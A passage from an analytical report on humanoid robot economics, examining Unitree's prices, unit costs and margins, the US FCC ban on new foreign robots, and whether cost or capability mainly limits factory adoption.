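| Unit cost (yuan) | 73,200 | 80,100 | 61,300 |
| Gross margin | 87.67% | 69.26% | 63.18% |

Unitree's average price per robot fell by 72% in two years, while its unit cost fell by only 16%. Cheaper production accounted for about 12,000 yuan of the 427,000 yuan price drop. The other 415,000 was profit that Unitree gave up on each robot.

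But the 2023 figures are a poor starting point. The five robots sold that year were early versions of the full-size H1, sold when almost no other company had a humanoid on the market, and Unitree says their margin is not comparable with those of later years. Between 2024 and 2025 the price fell by 36% and unit cost by 23%. Even over that period, lower cost explains only a fifth of the fall in price.

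The mix of models also changed. The medium-sized G1, released in May 2024, has a lower price, cost and margin than the H1, and it quickly became Unitree's main humanoid. If an H1 always sold for 593,400 yuan and a G1 for 166,400, a shift from 22% H1s in 2024 to none in 2025 would produce the whole fall in the average price, without a price cut on either model. Unitree did cut prices in 2025 to defend its market share, but the prospectus does not give prices by model, so the two effects cannot be separated.

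The move to smaller robots also makes Unitree's cost reductions look larger than they were. If G1s made up a larger share of sales in 2025 than in 2024, the cost of any one model fell by less than 23%.

This is slow progress for a company that sold more than 12 times as many humanoids as the year before. Cumulative sales doubled almost four times during 2025, so the implied learning rate is only about 7%, far below the usual 20%. Unitree's four-legged robots probably explain much of the difference, because producing them had already lowered the cost of similar joints. If all the legged robots sold since 2023 are counted, cumulative sales doubled almost twice and the learning rate is 13%.

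The prospectus divides production cost into materials, labour and overhead only for the company as a whole.

| Share of production cost | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | 72.9% | 72.9% | 81.7% |
| Labour | 14.0% | 12.4% | 8.1% |
| Factory overhead | 13.2% | 14.6% | 10.2% |

If these shares applied to humanoids, the cost of materials per robot would have fallen by 14% in 2025, from 58,400 yuan to 50,100 yuan ($7,200). Labour and overhead together would have fallen by 48%, from 21,700 yuan to 11,200 yuan, because Unitree spread them over far more robots and its workers became faster. Materials make up a larger share of a humanoid's cost than of a four-legged robot's, so the true figure for materials is somewhat higher than $7,200. That is reasonably close to the $8,976 that Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate for the parts of a G1.

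Few customers pay the advertised minimum. *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发* (Zheng, 2026), a report on Unitree's presentation to investors, gives starting prices in China of 85,000 yuan for the G1 and 29,900 yuan for the R1 Air. The average humanoid sold in 2025 cost about twice the G1's starting price, presumably because many buyers chose versions with more joints or computing power.

### Where the low cost comes from

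Unitree makes its own joints, designing the motor, gearbox, electronics, sensors and cooling to fit in one housing. It also makes its own lidar. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that its motors can cost as little as 30 to 40% of equivalent Western ones. In 2025 Unitree spent 794 million yuan on materials, half of it on machined, cast and moulded parts and most of the rest on electronics, wiring and batteries. Its listed purchases include no finished actuators. The largest supplier received only 5.4% of the total, so Unitree can make suppliers compete for its orders.

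A company that makes its own parts also avoids paying a supplier's profit. Unitree sells arms, lidar and other components to outside customers at a gross margin of 59%, so those customers pay about two and a half times what the components cost to produce. A robot maker that bought all its parts at that markup would have a much higher unit cost than Unitree.

The four-legged robots supply the volume that makes this worthwhile. Unitree sold about 33,300 of them from 2023 to 2025, compared with 5,632 humanoids. Assuming an average of 12 joints per four-legged robot and 25 per humanoid, Unitree made almost four times as many joints as it would have for humanoids alone. At a 20% learning rate, the extra volume would make each joint about 35% cheaper. The real effect is smaller because the joints come in several sizes.

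Cheng explains in *What is the secret behind Unitree's high gross margins?* that the company's four-legged robots and humanoids also share batteries, control software and structural designs. People close to Unitree told Knuhtsen and colleagues that the H1 was essentially a four-legged robot standing on two legs. This overlap helps explain how the company produced its first five humanoids for about $10,000 each.

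Chinese humanoid makers can buy cheap parts nearby because the country's car and drone industries also use small motors, motor electronics, encoders and batteries. China built 31.3 million vehicles in 2024, about 41% of them electric or plug-in hybrid, and it has more than 3,000 suppliers of drone components. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that Chinese components cost 20 to 40% less than Western ones, and samples often arrive the same day or the next. Unitree can have a redesigned actuator ready to test within weeks.

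Labour is a small part of Unitree's own costs, but at the $50 an hour assumed earlier for a Western maker, the same work would raise the unit cost by almost half. Suppliers' wages also affect the price of every part. Cheap electricity makes little difference, since Unitree's whole power bill was 0.4% of its cost of sales.

Government support does not explain much of the unit cost either. Unitree received grants of 17.7 million yuan in 2025, about 1% of its revenue, and tax concessions worth 104 million yuan. Neither is included in the unit costs in the table. Its suppliers may have received support that made their parts cheaper, but that would not appear in Unitree's accounts.

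The remaining savings come from the G1 itself, which is smaller than a full-size factory robot, carries lighter loads and has cheaper, low-ratio gearing. These choices matter more than where the parts come from. Morgan Stanley's estimate of $46,000 for the materials in Optimus Gen 2 assumes Chinese suppliers, yet it is five times the estimate for the G1. The difference in weight accounts for a factor of about 1.6. Most of the remaining threefold gap must come from Unitree's in-house production and the design, particularly the hands, which may cost more on Optimus than all the parts of a G1.

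### What a Western maker could copy

| Source of low cost | Can a Western maker copy it? |
|---|---|
| Smaller robot with simpler joints | Yes, if customers accept lighter loads |
| Joints made in-house | Yes, but it needs high volume to pay for the equipment |
| Parts shared with another product | Only with a second product that sells in large numbers |
| Chinese suppliers | Yes, by importing parts, subject to trade rules |
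| Suppliers within a day's reach | Only by moving engineers to China |
| Chinese wages | Only by assembling there or automating |

Some American companies have already adopted part of this approach. Sunday Robotics, Dyna and XDOF run their hardware teams from China, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, and Tesla buys parts for Optimus there.

The second product is harder to find. Boston Dynamics has sold its four-legged Spot for years, but its starting price is $74,500, according to *Securing the Robotics Supply Chain* (Bethel, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). Unitree's cheapest four-legged robot now costs about $1,600, so hobbyists buy it as well as companies. A carmaker can use its purchasing and factory skills to make a robot, but the robot needs joints that cars don't use.

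An American company that matched Unitree's design and parts prices would spend about $9,000 on the parts for a G1 and $5,000 on labour. Its unit cost would be at least $14,000, about 60% more than Unitree's average but still far below that of current American robots. To get those parts prices, however, it would have to make motors as cheaply as Unitree does, which requires high production volume.

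Unitree has also spent little on development. Its research and development cost 145 million yuan ($21 million) in 2025, less than a quarter of what Agility spent. That is about $730 for each of the 28,252 legged robots Unitree sold that year. Its project for small two-legged robots cost only 54 million yuan ($7.7 million) over three years. A Western maker could spend this little only if it also sold mainly to customers who program the robots themselves. Factories usually expect a robot to arrive with the software for the job.

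### Competition and research spending

Unitree's low prices do not depend on investors covering losses. The table compares Unitree with two other Chinese humanoid makers, using figures from the prospectus. Its overheads there exclude a one-time, non-cash charge of 349 million yuan for employee shares.

| Share of 2025 revenue | Unitree | UBTECH | Leju |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | 60% | 38% | 41% |
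| Research and development | 9% | 25% | 25% |
| Sales and administration | 11% | 40% | 45% |
| Left over | 41% | −28% | −29% |

UBTECH and Leju sold their products for more than the production cost, but after other expenses each lost almost 30 yuan on every 100 yuan of sales. They could not match a large price cut by Unitree for long without new funding. Unitree could have charged about 94,000 yuan for its average humanoid in 2025, 43% less than it did, and still covered the unit cost and its other spending per robot.

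Unitree's quarterly gross margin fell from 58.42% to 50.58% over the first three quarters of 2026, according to Z Finance's *宇树上市首份季报* (2026). A 16% fall in the average price would have been enough to cause this if unit costs had stayed the same, though a change in the mix of products could also have contributed. AgiBot, its main rival, shipped about 9,700 humanoids in the first half of the year to Unitree's 7,000. Knuhtsen and colleagues heard of G1 deals well below $20,000, when the usual price before tax was $27,300.

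Unitree's research spending rose at the same time, reaching 127 million yuan in the third quarter. That was three and a half times as much as a year earlier and 19.1% of revenue, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026). The company attributes the increase mainly to AI models, computing, a larger research team and new products. Quarterly profit fell by 17% although revenue grew by 70%. Over the first nine months, research and selling costs rose by 327 million yuan, while gross profit rose by 284 million.

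Unitree's development costs were therefore low in 2025 partly because it had not yet tried to build software that would let its robots do useful work. The robots could already walk, dance and recover from a push, and Unitree is now paying for that software. At the end of September it held 7.35 billion yuan in cash, most of it from its stock-market listing in August. That is enough for 14 years of research at the third-quarter rate.

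Other Chinese companies also report low costs. EngineAI, a maker in Shenzhen, said in August 2026 that a general-purpose humanoid able to do practical tasks now costs less than 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), compared with more than 1 million yuan three years earlier. Its chief executive, Zhao Tongyang, said the figure referred to robots for factories and homes, not toys, according to TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026). EngineAI did not publish a parts list, and it is unclear what work such a robot can do or whether the figure includes assembly.

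The figure is still plausible. Unitree lists its full-size H2 at $29,900. If the company earned its 2025 humanoid margin on that robot, the H2 would cost about $11,000 to produce. At its lower margin from the third quarter of 2026, the H2 would cost about $14,800. The fall from a million yuan is less informative, because robots built three years ago were often prototypes made a few at a time.

### The American ban on new foreign robots

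Foreign buyers supplied 44% of Unitree's revenue in 2025, and its American list prices are only slightly higher than its Chinese ones. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) restricted sales in the United States by adding "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that it treats as a threat to national security. Equipment on the list cannot receive new FCC authorisation, which most electronic devices need before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States.

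The order followed a finding by security agencies that such robots could collect data on Americans, that attackers could control them remotely, and that relying on foreign suppliers was itself a risk. It applies to robots from every foreign country, although the law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) that observers widely understand China to be the target. It covers mobile robots, including humanoids, four-legged robots and wheeled machines that navigate by themselves. Many traditional industrial arms remain under separate rules, according to Bethel and colleagues, so the order could make humanoids more expensive without affecting one of their main competitors.

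The ban has several limits. According to an FCC fact sheet, companies may keep importing and selling models the agency had already authorised, owners may keep using their robots, and federal agencies are exempt. Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* reports that authorised robots can receive software updates until at least January 2029. A maker can also ask the Department of War for conditional approval. The restrictions were still in force in October, when the FCC gave Intel a waiver for foreign-made factory robots, as TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reported.

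An American factory can therefore still buy a Chinese humanoid if the FCC authorised that model before the ban. The ban will matter more as those models age, because any new model or variant needs a new authorisation. Unitree often releases new humanoids and changes the hardware of existing ones. American buyers could be left with the 2026 versions while factories elsewhere buy better or cheaper robots.

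American makers may have difficulty too. LexBlog (2026) explains that "foreign-produced" means anything that does not qualify as a domestic product under the Buy American rules for government purchasing. These rules normally require more than 65% of the cost of components to be American. Actuators alone usually account for more than 35% of that cost, so a robot with imported actuators would fail this requirement even if every other part were American.

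Bethel and colleagues report that nobody in the United States makes the motors for humanoid actuators. A company that assembles its own actuators from imported motors might still qualify, depending on how the FCC counts them. It is also unclear how the agency will treat foreign-owned companies that build robots in the United States, such as Boston Dynamics.

### Tariffs and parts from outside China

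A tariff raises the price of an imported robot but still lets a factory buy it. At the 100% rate the United States charges on Chinese electric cars, the $29,900 H2 would cost $59,800. In the earlier break-even example, which includes Agility's charges for deployment and service, the H2 would then have to work at 43% of a person's pace to pay for itself, up from 38%. Even a very high tariff would therefore matter less than whether the robot can do the job at half a person's speed. The FCC's order does not affect factories outside the United States, where local tariffs and service are the main additions to the Chinese price.

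Building without Chinese parts is a larger obstacle, because it affects Western makers as well. Avoiding Chinese suppliers nearly triples Morgan Stanley's cost estimate for Optimus Gen 2. The price differences that Knuhtsen and colleagues report allow a similar estimate for the G1. It assumes that actuators make up 60% of the robot's $8,976 of parts and cost 2.5 to 3.3 times as much in the West, as their motors do. If the other parts cost 1.25 to 1.67 times as much, all the parts together would cost $18,000 to $24,000, or 2 to 2.7 times the Chinese figure.

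Both estimates assume that non-Chinese suppliers exist and can deliver. For some parts, such as magnets, they would first have to build new capacity. Prices could start higher than estimated, then fall as those suppliers gain experience.

If the same ratios applied to the whole unit cost of a robot like the H2, a Western maker would spend roughly $22,000 to $40,000 on each one. With a carmaker's ratio of price to manufacturing cost, the robot would sell for $33,000 to $60,000, and deployment would bring the factory's total outlay to between $53,000 and $80,000. A half-speed robot would not quite pay for itself within two years, for which the outlay limit was $50,000, but it would within five years, for which the limit was $95,000 after discounting. The maker would have to sell as many joints as Unitree does to reach these costs, and the five-year payback assumes that the robot works at half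 a person's pace for 4,000 hours a year.

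## Is cost or capability the tighter limit?

Whether a humanoid can keep up half a person's pace for 4,000 hours a year is a question about capability. Edwards's claim that cost is the main obstacle assumes that the robots are nearly good enough already. The argument behind it has four premises:

1. Humanoids can already do some factory jobs well enough.
2. At present prices, few of those jobs pay.
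3. Lower prices alone would bring wide adoption.
4. Makers can cut costs sooner than they can make the robots more capable.

If humanoids can do some factory jobs but are worth their price in few of them, then cost is limiting sales, and factories will not buy many at today's prices. The stronger claim, that cost matters more than capability, also requires that low prices alone would be enough to make factories buy many. Even if price is the bigger obstacle today, a maker might win more customers by improving its software if that takes less time than cutting costs.

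### Can humanoids already do factory jobs?

Figure's trial at BMW's Spartanburg plant is one of the best-documented in a car factory. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes how the Figure 02 robot took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed three of them on a welding fixture, each within 5 mm of its correct position. Ordinary industrial arms then welded them. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that two robots worked ten-hour shifts on weekdays. Figure reports more than 1,250 hours of running time and more than 90,000 parts loaded over 11 months, for more than 30,000 cars.

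Figure set three targets: a cycle of 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading; all three parts placed correctly in more than 99% of cycles; and no human interventions during a shift. It has not published how often the robots met them, but it mentions learning from "every intervention logged", so people evidently had to step in at times.

The published totals imply that the robots averaged roughly 56% of their target rate. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts is 30,000 cycles, or one every 150 seconds of running time, compared with a target of 84 seconds. The robots may have spent the extra time waiting for the line, or worked slowly in the early months of testing.

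BMW confirms the number of cars. Torka, writing for the company in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, says the robots proved they could safely do precise, repeatable work in real production, but gives no success rate. BMW has now chosen a different job for the newer Figure 03, which will pick unsorted parts out of large containers and put them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. BMW describes this task as common in car plants.

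Agility's record is longer but harder to interpret. Its 65,000 hours are about what 16 robots would accumulate in one year of two-shift work. According to 智东西, the company's filing describes Digit as in use, or soon to be, at the nine customer sites. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) counts only one customer-confirmed deployment, and three robots at Agility's flagship customer. *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)*, from New Market Pitch, which sells market reports, gives a rough estimate of 75 Digits installed worldwide, with a range of 40 to 150. It counts sustained work at two sites, GXO's warehouse in Georgia and a Schaeffler factory in South Carolina where Digit has run eight-hour shifts since early 2025.

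At the GXO site, Digit lifts plastic boxes from mobile robots and puts them on conveyors. *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) attributes the count of more than 100,000 boxes to GXO, so the figure does not come only from Agility. The robots handled about 98% of the boxes correctly. 钛媒体 divides the total by the 17 months it took and gets 196 boxes a day, which it considers no more than one worker's output in one shift.

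In a conference demonstration that Knuhtsen and colleagues describe, Digit moved 66 boxes an hour. At that rate, a single robot could have handled the daily average in three hours, so the average does not prove that Digit is slow. The site may have had few boxes to transfer, or the robots may have been out of use much of the time. GXO's total shows that Digit can do the job but is poor evidence that it can do so all day.

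Other makers report less progress. Michael Tam, UBTECH's chief brand officer, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that its Walker S2 was 30 to 50% as productive as a person, and only in certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and checking quality. UBTECH was aiming for 80% by 2027. That month, Musk told investors that Tesla's factories were not yet using Optimus to any material extent and that the robots were mainly learning. Hyundai plans to start Atlas on sorting parts for the assembly line at its Georgia plant in 2028 and move it to assembling components by 2030. Tesla and Hyundai could supply their own factories at cost, so a high selling price cannot explain the delay, though a high unit cost could still contribute.

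Safety also limits where the robots can work. Quartz (2026) reports that Agility intends the next Digit to work in spaces shared with people rather than in separate areas. Amazon, one of Agility's investors, has completed several Digit pilots. When GeekWire asked whether Amazon was an active customer, Agility replied that it looked forward to working with Amazon again after launching the new model, which Agility calls the first "cooperatively safe" humanoid. Amazon could afford a few dozen robots at $200,000 each, so price is probably not the main reason for the pause.

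Humanoids can do some factory work, mainly moving light boxes and loading parts in areas set up for them. The public evidence that they can do it without help is much weaker.

### How many robots one person can watch

Edwards hopes that one supervisor will look after 50 or more robots, but he gives no example of a humanoid fleet that works this way. The ratio depends on how often the robots need help and how long each problem takes to solve:

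robots per supervisor = 60 ÷ (calls for help per robot per hour × minutes per call)

In the table, each call is assumed to take three minutes. The work rates are Digit's 66 boxes an hour and the 1,000 parcels an hour that Edwards gives for the best humanoid demonstrations.

| Job | Attempts that need help | Calls per robot per hour | Robots per supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving boxes | 2% | 1.3 | 15 |
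| Moving boxes | 0.5% | 0.3 | 60 |
| Sorting parcels | 2% | 20 | 1 |
| Sorting parcels | 0.1% | 1 | 20 |

These are upper limits, because they assume the supervisor is busy every minute, and calls sometimes arrive together. If every box that Digit mishandled at GXO needed a person, one supervisor could handle at most 15 robots at the 98% accuracy. At the $30.50 wage used earlier, supervision would then cost about $8,100 a year per robot, compared with $2,400 at Edwards's ratio. The difference is equivalent to reducing the robot's speed, measured as a percentage of human pace, by nearly five points.

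A faster robot makes more mistakes per hour at the same error rate, so it has to be more accurate to need the same supervision. Fixing each mistake faster reduces the supervision needed, just as making fewer mistakes does. If a remote worker could solve each parcel problem in ten seconds by clicking on an image, one person could watch 18 robots even at a 2% error rate. A person who has to walk over and pick up a dropped part cannot work that fast.

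Figure's target of no interventions in a shift is much stricter. A ten-hour shift has room for about 430 cycles of 84 seconds. To have a 90% chance of completing them all without help, a robot would need a success rate of 99.975% per cycle. Edwards expects supervision to become rarer, but not to disappear, because each intervention provides training data.

### Do those jobs pay at today's prices?

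GXO had seen no return from its humanoids by August 2026, likely because they cost more per box than workers do. GXO's fee is not public, but at Agility's standard fee of $102,000 a year, one leased Digit that moved 100,000 boxes in 17 months would cost about $1.40 per box. A worker who moved 66 boxes an hour without a pause would cost $0.46 per box. But people in this job also wait for the other machines, and a worker who spent a full shift there every weekday for those 17 months to move the same number would cost $0.90 per box. One robot would therefore cost about 60% more than that worker, or several times as much if the site needed all three of its robots.

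A much cheaper robot can change the result. Knuhtsen and colleagues calculate that Unitree's G1 can do the same kind of work for less than $30 an hour, even with a person controlling every movement remotely. They assume that the robot lasts two years, works two shifts a day with its usual cooling breaks, and needs a service contract costing 15% of its price each year.

At $27,300, such a robot would cost about $17,700 a year, or $7 to $9 for each hour of actual work. That leaves $21 to $23 an hour for the operator, who would have to switch to another robot while the first one cooled. An operator on the American wage of $30.50 would be too expensive, but one in a country with lower wages might not be. The saving would then come from moving the labour abroad rather than replacing it. The example supports Edwards's view that a low price can make a limited robot worthwhile, but only for customers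 willing to depend on remote operators.

Research on computer vision shows that cost can hold back automation even when the technology works. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimated which visual tasks American companies could save money by automating with systems accurate enough to do them. At the costs of the time, those tasks accounted for 23% of the wages paid for visual tasks.

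One of their examples was a small bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the cost of a custom vision system. AI has become cheaper and more flexible since then, so the 23% figure is out of date. But small tasks are still hard to automate economically wherever each one needs its own set-up.

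A general-purpose robot should have less of this problem because it can combine many small tasks, but how much less depends on the cost of adding each one. At $30.50 an hour, a task that takes up 6% of a full-time worker's day is worth about $3,800 a year. If setting it up cost $20,000, the same as Agility's deployment fee, the task would not repay that within five years, even if the factory already owned a robot with time to spare.

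The evidence for the second premise is therefore strong, but it does not settle whether cost or capability is the tighter limit. Automating a task can be unprofitable because the robot costs too much or because it does too little. Svanberg and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that the system could do the task, which is not yet true for most factory work.

### The evidence from cheap robots

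Unitree sold 5,215 humanoids in 2025 at an average price of about $24,000. Caixin's *宇树发布上市后首份财报 营收增速放缓、利润下降* (2026) reports that the company's robots go mainly to commercial performances and research and have not yet entered production work on a large scale. This suggests that low prices alone are not enough to bring wide adoption in factories.

Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that up to 250 of the humanoids Unitree shipped in 2025, less than 5% of that year's sales, went to industrial pilots or productive work. By June 2026 they thought more than 250 were probably at work. They found one company with 30 G1s and several with five or six. Nexithon Technologies reports that Alex Zhou, the founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, told Bloomberg that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025 but only a few thousand were doing work.

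Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, names cost, technology and market acceptance as three limits on wide use, 胡 (2026) reports in *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%*. In August 2026, Wang said factory work was not yet ready for large-scale rollout, and the company's shares opened about 15% lower, Caixin reported. His admission is more credible because he has a financial interest in telling investors that the robots are ready.

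Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that the early G1 was too weak for its price to matter, and that later versions are becoming usable. The first robots overheated, so they could carry a light load only about 8% of the time, and someone else would otherwise have had to move the boxes. The improved version can work half to two-thirds of the time.

Suppose a G1 is available for 4,000 hours a year and keeps up with a person while running. At the $30.50 wage, it would replace about $10,000 of labour a year if it worked 8% of the time, and $61,000 to $81,000 if it worked half to two-thirds of the time. Over a two-year life, that better endurance is worth $102,000 to $143,000, or about a third less if the robot needs an operator at $10 an hour. Unitree cut the price from more than $50,000 to $27,300 over roughly the same period as the endurance improved, saving a buyer about $23,000. Even with an operator,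 the better endurance was therefore worth at least three times as much to a factory as the price cut.

The reply defends the G1 but weakens the premise that lower prices alone would bring wide adoption. Factories began to use the robot when it became cheaper and more capable, and its capability improved more than its price. Knuhtsen and colleagues also think software probably limits the existing deployments. The robots mostly carry light boxes, and people still control most of them remotely.

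Unitree's sales are not a clean test of the premise, because its G1 differs from Agility's Digit in size, strength, software and support as well as price. Agility supplies software that connects its robots to a warehouse's own systems, while Unitree has sold mainly to people who write their own programs. A factory that buys a G1 has to pay an integrator or its own engineers to make it useful, so a working G1 costs well above its list price.

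Low wages also make the test harder to pass in China, where Unitree earns more than half of its revenue. At the $7 an hour assumed earlier for assembly workers there, 4,000 hours of labour a year cost $28,000. A robot that does half a person's work saves at most $14,000 a year, so a $27,300 robot takes about two years to pay for itself even if service is free. In the United States the same robot would replace labour worth more than four times as much, but buyers there face the ban on new foreign models.

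Factories also take a long time to try new equipment, so sales to date may understate demand for the improved G1, whose cooling Unitree upgraded only in October 2025. BMW Group put AEON, a wheeled humanoid from Hexagon, through a theoretical evaluation and laboratory tests before trying it in its Leipzig plant in December 2025. It planned a second trial from April 2026 and a pilot that summer. A carmaker that became interested in the G1 in October 2025 might not yet be ready to place a large order.

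UBTECH's sales also suggest that price is not the main obstacle. Its full-size humanoids cost about three times as much as Unitree's, yet it sold 921 of them in the first half of 2026. The company concentrates on factories, though not all of its robots went to production lines. If price were the main obstacle, it should have struggled to sell any. IDTechEx likewise considers lower cost necessary for wide adoption but not sufficient.

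### Can costs fall faster than capability rises?

Edwards treats large-scale manufacturing as the next step, and cost cuts have the advantage of being fairly predictable. IDTechEx's price forecast, for example, amounts to a fall of about 17% a year from 2024 to 2030. Chinese makers can also cut costs without factory customers, because they can build volume by selling robots for research and shows.

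The same percentage price cut saves the buyer less as the robot becomes cheaper. In the earlier example of a robot that works 4,000 hours a year for five years, each additional percentage point of human pace is worth $6,100 to the buyer before discounting. A 17% price cut saves $34,000 on a $200,000 robot, the value of nearly six points, but only $5,100 on a $30,000 robot, less than the value of one point. If UBTECH raised its robots from 50% of human productivity to its target of 80%, the gain would be worth $183,000, about twice what customers pay for the robot.

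On some narrow tasks, capability has risen by that much in less than two years. In June 2025 Figure reported that it had cut its robot's handling time from about five seconds per parcel to about four in roughly three months, raising its rate from about 720 parcels an hour to nearly 900. Robotera's robots in Shenzhen later handled about 1,200 an hour, roughly matching a skilled worker. If the work was comparable, the best humanoids went from 60% of human pace to parity. But the parcels and working conditions differed, and Robotera's result took months of on-site engineering, so these figures don't show what a robot can do on arrival at a new factory.

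Physical Intelligence, an American company that trains AI models for robots, found a more general method. It trained its model on real robots, using the model's own attempts and human corrections. The company reported in November 2025 that this more than doubled the rate of work on some of its hardest tasks and roughly halved the failures. The tasks included folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso, and all were done by robot arms rather than complete humanoids. In 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2, a model that it says can control a robot's whole body.

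Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot makers iRobot and Rethink Robotics, is one of the best-known sceptics. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that humanoid companies are collecting the wrong data. Many train their robots on videos of people working, which show how hands move but not what they feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. Brooks describes an experiment in which a person took about four times as long to pick up and light a match with numbed fingertips. On this view, more video or a larger model won't make a robot dexterous unless the robot also has a good sense of touch.

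Brooks also thinks full-size walking robots are unsafe to stand near, because of the energy they release when they fall, and expects future "humanoids" to roll on wheels. He is co-founder and chief technology officer of Robust.AI, which makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he too has a commercial interest in the outcome.

The argument about touch applies mainly to jobs such as handling cables and inserting connectors. A robot can move plastic boxes with simple grippers, and Figure 02 loaded sheet metal without human-like touch. Makers are also starting to improve touch sensing. Figure 03 has touch sensors in its hands and cameras in its palms. Brooks may still be right that these are far less sensitive than human hands, and touch sensors add to the robot's cost and wear. Making robots better at dexterous work therefore requires more expensive hardware as well as better software, at least until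 the sensors become cheap.

A survey from Siemens and the University of Wuppertal suggests that dexterity is only part of the difficulty. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) assessed 324 AI models that can control robot arms or hands against 149 requirements for industrial use, including safety, reaction speed, reliable perception and the cost of connecting the model to existing equipment. Even the best models met only a fraction of the requirements, and most did well in one or two areas and poorly in the rest.

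The survey probably understates what the best systems can do. Kube and colleagues deliberately chose a conservative method, and they used a language model, checked against experts, to make most of the 48,276 judgements. Research papers also often leave out safety and integration, which companies add later. A factory still needs that work done before it can use a system, and Kube and colleagues conclude that the work will take more than better benchmark scores. They also note that lightweight industrial arms are already precise enough for many jobs, and that the lack of flexible control now limits their use more than the hardware does.

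Unitree is acting as though capability is the more urgent problem. Its prices are already among the lowest in the industry, and it plans to spend 2.02 billion yuan on AI models for its robots, equal to about a third of what its stock-market listing raised. According to 胡, Wang said in August that this work takes more of the company's money and staff than anything else. Unitree may be responding to competition from AgiBot as much as to the needs of factories. But it could have used the same money to cut prices if its managers believed that would bring in factory customers.

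The cost of a humanoid robot's hardware falls fairly steadily as production grows. For factory buyers, though, recent gains in speed and endurance have been worth more than the price cuts, and AI for robots is still improving quickly. Progress is harder to predict in dexterity and in the sustained reliability a factory needs before it can leave a robot unattended.

### Which limit applies to which robots and jobs

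One way to compare the two limits is to imagine removing each of them completely. If the robot were free, the buyer would save its price. If it worked at full human pace, the buyer would gain the value of the work it currently fails to do. Price is therefore the tighter limit when:

price > (1 − relative throughput) × value of a person's work over the robot's life

For a robot that lasts five years, the table shows the pace above which price is a larger obstacle than capability.

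| Robot price | $30.50 wage, 4,000 hours a year | $30.50 wage, 2,080 hours a year | $10 wage, 4,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 51% | 5% | any pace |
| $200,000 | 67% | 37% | any pace |
| $90,000 | 85% | 72% | 55% |
| $30,000 | 95% | 91% | 85% |

Edwards's view makes most sense for the robot he describes, which costs several hundred thousand dollars. If that robot costs $300,000 and works at half human pace, cost and capability are almost equally tight limits in an American factory with two shifts. With one shift, or at a much lower wage, cost is the tighter limit. For a $30,000 robot, capability is the tighter limit unless the robot is already nearly as productive as a person.

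Cost probably limits Digit more than capability does when it moves light boxes. If it can sustain the 66 boxes an hour from the demonstration, it works at close to human pace but lacks enough work each day to justify a lease of $8,500 a month. A lower price would let it pay for itself at sites with fewer boxes to move. For work among people, safety is the first obstacle, because a site has no use for a robot that cannot work there safely, whatever its price.

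UBTECH's robots cost about $90,000 and are 30 to 50% as productive as a human. This puts them below the threshold in all three columns, so capability limits them more than price does. Capability is also the tighter limit for the G1, which has to stop and cool for a third to half of the time and usually needs an operator. Faster, more independent versions could find many buyers at the current price.

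In parcel sorting, the best humanoids now work at roughly a skilled worker's pace, but specialised machines are up to three times as fast. To compete, a humanoid has to be much cheaper or much faster, and a low price could be enough at sites with too few parcels to keep a specialised machine busy. In sheet-metal loading, Figure's robots have shown they can do the basic task. Whether they can do it in 84 seconds per cycle without interventions matters more than their price, because a missed cycle can hold up the expensive welding equipment behind them.

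Capability is the only limit that matters for most final assembly, because a robot that cannot fit a wiring harness would not replace the worker who does, even if it were free. BroBible's *BMW Doubles Down On Free Labor, Adding Humanoid Robots In Europe* quotes a robotics executive speaking about AEON, who could not see a robot "jumping into a moving car and assembling parts" in the near future. Such work is a large part of the manual work that remains in car plants. Hyundai does not expect Atlas to begin assembling components until around 2030.
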